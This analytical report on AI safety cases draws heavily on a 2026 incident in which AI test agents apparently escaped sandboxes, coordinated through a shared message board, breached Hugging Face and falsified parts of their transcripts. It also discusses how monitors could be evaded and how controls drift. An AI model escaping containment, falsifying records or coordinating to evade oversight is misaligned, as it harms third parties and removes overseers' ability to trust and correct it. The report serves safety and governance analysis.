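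Other evidence in a safety case also depends on isolation between agents, because testing one agent alone shows only what it can do alone. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI systems might be far more capable when they pool their efforts, and that testing a thousand of them together would be difficult. METR found that the agents in July reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

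OpenAI had evidence that its isolation premises were false before the 19 July alert that led to the full investigation. An agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, during a training run, and an internal team noticed such activity in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought the shared service down. Security staff closed a known route to higher privileges, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild.

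Closing a known gap is enough to repair an independent condition. For example, locking a door that a technician left unlocked restores the premise. For a model-dependent condition, someone also has to ask whether the model that found this gap could find another. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

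Other safeguards might have made up for the failed isolation, but the agents ran without the system prompts, classifiers and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. In an evaluation built afterwards, OpenAI found that the production system prompt and supporting software can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI already monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. The argument that the tests were safe for outsiders therefore rested almost entirely on isolation.

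Some deployment claims still held after the incident. OpenAI states in its technical report that the incident did not affect customer data or products, and that the test settings did not reflect its production environments. A safety case for ChatGPT with its usual safeguards would therefore not have lost a premise just because the sandboxes failed. But it would have gained a defeater if it assumed that nobody could reach customer systems from the research network, because agents now had administrator rights on part of that network. Showing that the boundary would have held against agents trying to cross it would take separate evidence.

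The safety argument gave Hugging Face no guarantee once isolation had failed. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. This gave little protection, because any agent willing to continue could use what the others had posted.

For METR's account, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier escapes in training or the later break-in at OpenAI, and they did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. The statements about customer data and missing monitors therefore come only from OpenAI.

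### Monitoring as a second premise

OpenAI has since changed both the isolation premise and the safeguards behind it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says it has designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service does not by itself give access to the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

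OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September, add repeated tests of containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the advice to use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack sandboxes and every service a model could access. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, so this tests the sandbox against the model it has to contain. A condition that depends on the model needs this kind of evidence, though it becomes outdated as training continues.

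By November, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet and that several separate boundaries surround each sandbox. Removing the connection is a bigger improvement than guarding it, because it puts part of the isolation premise back under people's control. A model can't misuse a connection that has been removed, although it may still find one that the engineers overlooked.

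To test its expanded monitoring, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this test the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network configuration to get limited internet access. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

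Adding monitoring to isolation changes the argument's premise from the agents never getting out to their not causing serious harm before somebody stops them. Thirty minutes to an alert and another 30 for the staff to decide add up to an hour, and the July agents needed more than 30 hours. OpenAI also has a central control that stops a workload's output within 35 seconds of the order, so most of the delay after an alert comes from the staff's decision.

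A simple formula from Clymer and colleagues shows how much the second layer can be worth. Suppose the developer shuts everything down as soon as it catches one attempt to cause harm, and the model keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught. If *s* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the developer catches it, the chance that the model succeeds first is:

$$\frac{s}{s + c}$$

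Suppose, using invented figures, that *s* is 1%. If the developer catches 49% of attempts (*c*), the model has a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If most of the monitors are off and *c* is only 1%, that chance rises to 50%. The formula treats attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues point out that they are not, because a model can learn from attempts that nobody caught. They suggest giving the model some failed practice attempts before measuring *s*. The July agents' message board had a similar effect, because it passed one agent's discoveries on to the next.

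The new premise also depends on the model. In July, more than 30 hours passed between escape and breach, but that was one set of agents working out what to do as they went. A faster model, or one that already had their notes, might need much less than an hour.

Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* also notes that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. More fundamentally, recorded agents can't react to a monitor. The originals ran without one, and a model that expects somebody to read its reasoning may reason or act differently. The agents in July had shown that they could adapt to an expected reader when they extensively researched how to alter their own transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them.

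OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the replay used those improvements, it tested the monitors on an incident that had helped shape them, and a fair test would use a different one.

A replay also cannot show that people would have acted. A team at OpenAI had already seen unauthorised internet access in late May, without any new monitor, and the tests still went ahead. The September escape is better evidence that people will act, because someone responded to a real alert and the company accepted a long pause.

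Even if the replay and the September escape both counted as fair trials, two detections out of two would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. They also aren't a fair sample, because an escape nobody noticed would not be on the list. According to Diario TI, the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring uses lightweight detectors that inspect the model's internal activity. To look for misses, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag to a more thorough reviewer. This can reveal what the detectors overlook, but only if the reviewer recognises it. METR reported in October that outside testers had found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used in July.

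OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers, so teams short of computing power will have a reason to ask for exemptions. The July tests were in effect an exempt workload. The claim that every run has a monitor therefore needs its own evidence. That evidence can come from people's records because the claim is mostly an independent condition.

### A model's influence on its own safety case

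A model can also affect the evidence, documents and reviews that make up its own safety case. RobotCorp's draft accounts for part of this risk by requiring tools to examine the agent's code in an environment the agent can't alter. Barrett and colleagues found that an attack on the assurance infrastructure, meaning the tools and records people use to judge safety, can itself be a route to harm.

The July incident is a small example. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it saw were all minor and did not stop the investigators from working out what had happened. But transcripts are the usual evidence for claims such as "the agent stayed within its task". If the agent can alter them, that evidence depends on the agent's honesty, which is often itself in doubt.

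OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts in a form that nobody can change afterwards, but this doesn't help if the agent has already made the transcript misleading. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI's monitoring compares the transcript with network logs and other data from outside the sandbox. This is a better check because the agent would have to falsify both consistently.

A model can also affect test results less deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a lot about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, even though one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models, but a safety case author could not assume that the rate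 of misconduct in production would match the rate in tests.

Review is also vulnerable, because people increasingly need AI to do it. METR's investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents are often unreliable, so readers can discount the findings accordingly. A safety case written under time pressure may include the same kind of analysis without that warning.

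One response is to ask several AI reviewers and trust them when they agree. Discussing deference arguments, Clymer and colleagues reason that AI advisers are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they are faking good behaviour, which the developer must then rule out. But agreement is weak evidence if the reviewers can coordinate. In July, more than a thousand agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to coordinate, so the reviewers' isolation would be another condition that the models themselves could make false.

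Barrett and colleagues also worry that, even without bad intentions, an AI system can write a coherent safety case that no human understands, and that the person who signs it may approve a deployment because the case is well written. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of personal understanding, backed by tests of whether that person can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised such tests, but nobody has taken them yet. A practical version might require the decision-maker to say, without help, which single fact would make the top-level claim fail. A decision-maker who can't answer is relying on the safety case's author, which may be the model itself.

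### Ordinary security failures and growing capability

A security engineer could read the July incident as a list of familiar mistakes: a shared service with internet access sat inside an environment meant to have none, staff noticed a breach but did not escalate it properly, and the monitors were off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Preventing these failures required no new science. The research group Epoch AI adds that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led people to expect models capable of such an attack. OpenAI could therefore have recognized before the tests began that whether isolation held would depend on the model being tested.

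In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The commentator thezvi argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that developers have to fix the training that produces such behaviour, and that nobody knows how. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents faked results, escaped from tests or did things their users had not wanted. This is strong evidence that the problem is not limited to one company, but weaker evidence that containment is getting harder, because the count also rises when companies run more agents and report more openly.

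The September escape supports both views. It began with a configuration fault, a very ordinary kind of security failure. But it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its systems, and a weaker model would probably not have exploited the fault.

A rough calculation separates the two factors. Suppose a sandbox has *k* flaws that could let an agent out, and that the model finds and uses each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that the sandbox holds is:

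$$(1 - q)^k$$

If the sandbox has 20 flaws and the model has a 0.1% chance of exploiting each one (*q*), the sandbox holds 98% of the time. If a better model raises *q* to 5%, it holds only 36% of the time, even with the same 20 flaws. Removing 18 of them raises this to 90%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how security that was good enough for one model can fail with the next. People who expect containment to weaken are talking about *q*, while those who call the incidents ordinary are mostly talking about the number of flaws (*k*), which good engineering can reduce.

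On balance, ordinary failures explain why the July incident went so far, since working monitors and a proper response in May would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But this doesn't make the isolation premise safe for later models. A developer should state which model it tested a sandbox against, and repeat the test before putting a more capable model inside.

OpenAI expects defence to improve along with attack, and in its August post on pacing model development it predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Their work could well keep *k* falling as *q* rises. Relying on them would also make more of the safety case model-dependent, because the developer would have to show that the models repairing the sandbox do so honestly and that the models watching it report what they find.

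## How long the claim holds: review dates, triggers and published reports

A deployment condition can be true at release and false a month later because engineers reroute traffic, a large customer gets an exemption, or someone puts a more capable model in an old sandbox. Whoever writes a safety case can set a validity period, which is how long the case holds before someone has to review it, and can name triggers, which are events that force an earlier review.

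Problems are found slowly if review dates are the only check. If a condition breaks at a random moment and only a six-monthly review can reveal it, it stays broken for three months on average. If each review has only an even chance of noticing the fault, the average rises to nine months. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and the company published a risk report during that time without noticing that they were off. Triggers can work much faster, but only if somebody is measuring what changes.

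### Indicators, thresholds, owners and actions

A record such as "we assume that the monitor reads every session" doesn't tell anyone what to do on the day it stops being true. The developer can add four things to it:

- an indicator, which is a measurement that would come out differently if the condition failed
- a threshold, the value at which the safety argument stops working
- an owner, a named person who receives the alert and has the power to act on it
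- an action, which may be to repair the condition, restrict the deployment until it holds again, or withdraw the model

Monitoring coverage is a good example because some real figures exist. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. If another developer had the same coverage and its coding agent ran a million sessions a week, the monitor would miss 1,000 of them. Each session would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of going unread if the misses were random, but if they were all the sessions of one exempt team, that team's agents would be unmonitored while overall coverage was still 99.9%. The indicator should therefore be the share of sessions that get a verdict within 30 minutes, calculated separately for each workload.

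Like the classifier's log, the monitoring system can't count sessions that never reached it, so the total has to come from the servers that run the model. A count there should also include products that nobody remembered to list, as happened with Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The threshold should come from the safety argument. Let *m* be the chance of serious harm in a monitored session, *u* the chance in an unmonitored one, and *L* the average chance per session that the safety case can tolerate. The coverage *c* then has to satisfy:

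$$c\,m + (1 - c)\,u \le L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge \frac{u - L}{u - m}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is two in 10 billion, which at a million sessions a week means about a 1% chance of serious harm in a year. If *m* is one in 10 billion and *u* is one in 100 million, coverage has to be at least 99%. If *u* is ten times higher, coverage has to be at least 99.9%. The developer probably knows *u* less well than the other numbers because it describes unmonitored sessions, so it makes sense to choose a cautious value for it.

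The formula also assumes that unmonitored sessions are otherwise ordinary, but they often aren't. A team may have asked for an exemption because its work is unusual, and OpenAI's tests in July 2026 ran without monitoring and with reduced safeguards. This is another reason to apply the threshold to each workload rather than to the company's average.

For a 99% requirement, the developer might write down the following rules:

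| Coverage in any workload | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99.5% | Monitoring lead | Record the figure |
| From 99% up to 99.5% | Engineer on call | Repair within 24 hours, then run the monitor on the missed sessions |
| Below 99%, or a repair is overdue | Monitoring lead | Restrict: agents in that workload can propose changes but not merge them |
| Below 99% for three days, or nobody can explain the gap | Chief risk officer | Withdraw the agent from that workload and mark the top-level claim as unsupported |
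| No figure available | Monitoring lead | Treat coverage as zero |

The monitoring lead must be able to restrict the agent without first asking the team that wants to keep using it, because otherwise that team is the real owner. The last row is included because a broken counter and a broken monitor may well have the same cause.

How often the count runs matters as much as the threshold. With a daily count and an hour to act, agents could run unwatched for 25 hours, which is close to the roughly 30 hours the agents in July took between escaping and breaching Hugging Face. An automatic hourly count would reduce this to two hours. But in a workload with 50 sessions a day, a single missed session lowers the day's coverage to 98% and would trigger a restriction. If the rules cause too many pointless restrictions, people will press to loosen them. The developer could instead measure small workloads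 over a week, so that one miss in 350 sessions leaves coverage at 99.7%, and keep a separate alarm for several misses in a row.

The developer needs a second indicator, such as the share of planted misconduct the monitor catches, because coverage does not measure whether the monitor recognises misconduct when it sees it. This second result should expire as soon as the developer changes the model.

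### Safety cases that update from live data

Feakins and colleagues think that research on AI safety cases focuses too narrowly on the decision to deploy, and that this focus misleads outsiders about what follows release. They cite another group of AI researchers who took a safety case to be something a developer confirms once, after which testing can stop. Safety engineers disparage safety cases that nobody opens again as "shelf-ware". Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system it covers.

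Feakins and colleagues are right that nobody has much reason to keep a document accurate after a release if it was written to win approval for that release. They acknowledge that the field has paid some attention to monitoring after release, and Clymer and colleagues' misuse case includes continuous red-teaming. Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion that arguments based on a company's organisation and culture matter only for weaker models. They suspect the reverse, and the failures of 2026 support them, since how far the July incident went depended heavily on whether staff escalated an early warning.

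A dynamic safety case is one that software keeps up to date from live data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part pipeline for this. A "builder" uses risk assessments, test results and monitoring data to update the safety case each time the developer changes or tests the system. A "validator" lets a government body or accredited third party check that the case is complete, that its evidence is authentic and that the controls still work. A "registry" stores the verified versions so that an auditor can trace what changed between them.

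In the monitoring example, the builder would read the coverage figure every hour. If coverage for one workload fell below 99%, it would mark the coverage claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The board would see that the safety case no longer supported its conclusion without waiting for the next review. The registry would also keep the version the board approved, because a case that changes every hour would otherwise leave no record of what anybody agreed to.

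The limits follow from three features of AI that, according to Lee and colleagues, traditional safety cases cope with badly:

- Developers discover many capabilities only after training, and some only after release. A live feed updates the claims that have a metric, and an ability nobody has thought of has none.
- Many evaluations have no correct answer to compare with, so they show only that the system is no worse than some existing process, which may never have had a safety assessment either. That comparison can look fine on a dashboard while both are unsafe.
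- The supplier of a model may update it without telling the company that built a product on it. The product's safety case then keeps collecting new data under the name of the old model.

Live data also can't show that the reasoning still works. A program can report 99.9% coverage without detecting that attackers have started splitting a harmful request across several accounts so that each session looks innocent. Someone still has to raise that doubt as a defeater. Automatic updating is best suited to conditions that a program can check, such as coverage, the age of a test result or the text of a system prompt, and should leave reviewers more time for the rest.

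### How conditions drift

Many of the conditions that have failed so far failed suddenly, through a wrong setting or a bad update. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for ways that conditions could also fail slowly. The team, from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, applied three hazard-analysis methods from older industries to a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent. They based this developer on public documents and assumed it had the usual controls, including monitoring, sandboxes and human review.

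In their model, the people who set policies and permissions influence how engineers use the agent, what the agent can do, how new code gets approved, and how the monitors work. Over weeks and months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows, and nobody updates the system prompt after a model upgrade. Each decision can be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the safety margin.

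Suppose, as an invented example, that four controls each miss 5% of problems and fail independently, so that about six problems in a million get past all four. If every miss rate drifts up to 10%, the team running each control would see only that its own rate had doubled, but 100 problems in a million would now get past all four, sixteen times as many as before.

The habit of deleting rules that produce few alerts is especially risky. A rule meant to catch a rare catastrophe should hardly ever fire, so a year without alerts is no reason to remove it.

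Model upgrades are more abrupt. The new model behaves differently as soon as it is deployed, but the monitors still have settings chosen for the old one. This is worse if staff get the new model before testing is complete. Human review also falls behind as use grows. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's staff read roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. If that number stays fixed while the number of sessions doubles, the share that a person reads halves.

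Carlucci and colleagues describe two further problems with review. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to check whether the code does what the explanation says, and may not ask what else the code does. RobotCorp's draft dealt with this by hiding the explanation at first. The second problem develops over months as the agent writes more of the tests and documentation. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests that should reveal it eventually share it. An indicator such as "the new code passes 99% of tests" can then stay the same while it loses its meaning.

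The team also looked for the owners of control duties in companies' published frameworks and related documents. Four duties had no publicly named owner: keeping the access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. They found a named role that can temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but none that can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these duties internally, but a reviewer outside the company cannot tell whether anyone is responsible for carrying out a commitment to restrict the model.

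A named owner can still act too late. In one of the failures in the analysis, the command to stop an agent arrives after the agent has done the damage, either because the warning was stuck in a queue or because the company's decision procedure took too long. The time from alert to intervention should therefore have its own indicator.

How much of this drift happens in practice is unknown. Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how oversight is supposed to operate and had no operational data to confirm their findings. They don't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and they used a language model to suggest some of the candidate hazards. The method behind the drift findings also assumes everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. The findings are best used as a list of things to measure.

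They suggest measuring monitoring coverage, time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they propose publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. The age of exceptions would be particularly easy to act on. If each one expired after, say, 30 days unless its owner renewed it, exceptions could not pile up unnoticed.

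### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Outsiders mostly have to judge deployment conditions from documents that developers publish. A useful report would list the conditions, the evidence for them and what would void the conclusion. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards comes closest to this, with its list of assumptions to watch.

In its broader reports on risk, Anthropic limits the conclusion partly by model and date. Anthropic (2025) gave a pilot report on sabotage by its models an evidence cutoff of 20 August and finalised it 67 days later, on 26 October. Stating the cutoff is good practice because readers can see which later changes the report couldn't have considered. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that its assessment applied to future models within a specified scope.

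The first regular risk report followed in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" was very low. This wording contains a simple trigger, because the claim does not cover a more capable model. But it would still cover a slightly weaker model with wider permissions and no monitor, which could be more dangerous than Opus 4.6 under supervision. The limit would be safer if it also specified the permissions and monitoring.

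METR, which had access to non-public material, judged in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The risk may still have been very low.

METR was more positive about Anthropic's separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, which argues through numbered claims, including one that the model cannot undermine the tests of its alignment. METR received an unredacted copy and reviewed two successive versions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) calls the evidence generally clear but asks for more analysis in places. Access to the redacted passages is valuable because developers have good reason to withhold details of monitoring and security from the public.

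A correction in April shows why the exact wording of a condition matters. On 7 April, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it amended the document to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Someone building a safety case on the first version could have claimed that the whole system had been tested. After the correction, the evidence covers only that component, and the connections between components need separate evidence.

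The second regular report came out on 14 August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it covers February to July, and that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also seemed less sure of its judgement on automated research, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be told apart. Saturation is a good example of a trigger, because a saturated test can no longer support the claim that models are below some level of ability, even though nothing about the deployment has changed.

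In the same report, Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap and corrected its February rating. The commentator thezvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. A developer that corrects its own published conclusions deserves more trust than one that never finds a mistake. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says that reports come out every three to six months and that this one is 186 pages long. Outsiders may therefore wait months to learn that a condition has failed, and then have to find the relevant passage. A short list of every condition that changed since the last report would help them more than a longer report would.

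In a policy change of 29 April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. If the Trust uses this power, the company will have less influence over who examines its arguments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a window of 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May, ten weeks after that window closed. Because the report states its window, readers can see that its conclusion doesn't cover May, which a publication date alone would not show.

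### What OpenAI publishes

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A reviewer would want to see this documentation for each model, but the framework describes a general process and doesn't disclose the conditions for any particular model.

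The framework also doesn't say who would restrict or withdraw a model already in use if one of the documented conditions occurred, or how quickly. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough mitigations. Once a model is in use, it promises to investigate incidents, contain them and update its report where appropriate. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases", which involve models getting around oversight, although the most serious failure of OpenAI's deployment conditions in 2026 happened in an internal test.

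OpenAI's September training guidelines treat safety cases as an aspiration, so they don't commit the company to completing one before each training run. Its more practical rules may be more useful for now. For example, the 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity has a trigger, a deadline and an action, and lacks only a publicly named owner. OpenAI's November account of its risk management also says that frontier training environments have no connection to the live internet. An auditor could disprove that by finding a connection, but couldn't test a general commitment to "appropriate safeguards" in the same way.

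### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harms such as weapons misuse and loss of control. A company can show compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission could begin enforcing these parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

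The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to prepare a report for the Commission's AI Office before placing a model on the market, justifying why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which" that justification "would no longer hold". The signatory must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, and provide the system prompt.

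The justification must include a safety margin, and in choosing it the company must consider that safeguards might be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". This means considering *P*(not *A*), the chance that a deployment condition fails, though the company does not have to put a number on it.

Measure 7.6 requires the company to revise its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or uses, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model". A near miss at OpenAI could therefore oblige Anthropic to review its own report. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at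 least every six months.

If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the company to act before proceeding. The possible actions include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". The Code thus covers most of what a good record of a condition needs, but it leaves several gaps:

- The company has to list the conditions but not attach an indicator or threshold to them. "Our safeguards become less effective" could count as a condition, and nobody would know when it had come true.
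- Responsibility attaches to risks and not to conditions. Measure 8.1 asks for executives who own each risk and for another who monitors the process and doesn't run research or products. A company could appoint them all and still have nobody in charge of monitoring coverage.
- An update after a failure is due "within a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed limit. The five business days that the Code mentions begin only once the company has confirmed its update.
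- The public version may leave the conditions out. A company has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary needs to give only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and access allow) have not changed. But a classifier can stop running, or a review team can fall behind, without any of these changing. The company would still have to update its report once it had reason to think its justification was failing, but a regular review is most useful for finding failures that nobody has noticed. Samwald and colleagues could have closed this gap by requiring the company to confirm every six months that each listed condition still holds, even if the model is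 the same.

OpenAI's version of the duty is weaker. Its framework says that every six months it will "determine whether to update" the report, and that no update is necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code requires an updated report by default. Its exception has no materiality qualifier and refers to propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. Under OpenAI's wording, giving a model new tools or wider network access might not count as a change, even though it could completely change the deployment envelope. OpenAI does repeat the general duty to update the report when something undermines its justification, and it may apply its rules more strictly than it describes them. But where the two differ, a company that has signed the Code should follow it.

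### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

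SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model". Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. The "conditions" are rules for users, such as a ban on weapons research, rather than facts the developer's safety argument depends on, such as the classifier being on. The law doesn't require a developer to say what would void its risk assessment.

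The law also has no equivalent of the EU's duty to update a report when something undermines it. A new or substantially modified model triggers a transparency report, and developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. If a safeguard fails while the model stays the same, the report can remain as it was. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives published conditions some legal weight on the day of publication, but the law doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was true then and has since become false.

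A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", which the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't use them to find out whether a condition still holds. Sending them is also one of the duties for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no publicly named owner.

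The two sets of rules differ most over what happens after a failure:

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer state what would void its risk conclusion? | Yes, to the AI Office | No |
| What forces a new report on a model? | A materially undermined justification, or six months with exceptions | A new or substantially modified model |
| Must the developer restrict or withdraw a model whose risk is no longer acceptable? | Yes, as necessary | Only if its own framework commits it to do so |
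| Must it report a theft of weights that has injured nobody? | Yes, within five days of learning that its model was involved | Not under the clause on stolen weights |

The last row matters because many other conditions depend on secure weights. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to the weights counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Thieves could steal the weights of a developer's most dangerous model, and the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until someone was hurt. By then, it might be too late to warn people or prepare a defence.

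Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as a foundational but limited regime, and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risk. The state could strengthen disclosure by requiring the confidential summaries to list each deployment condition with its latest measurement and the date of the last test, so that officials could compare them from one quarter to the next. It could also count the theft of a dangerous model's weights as an incident in itself. Neither change would require the state to approve models before release.
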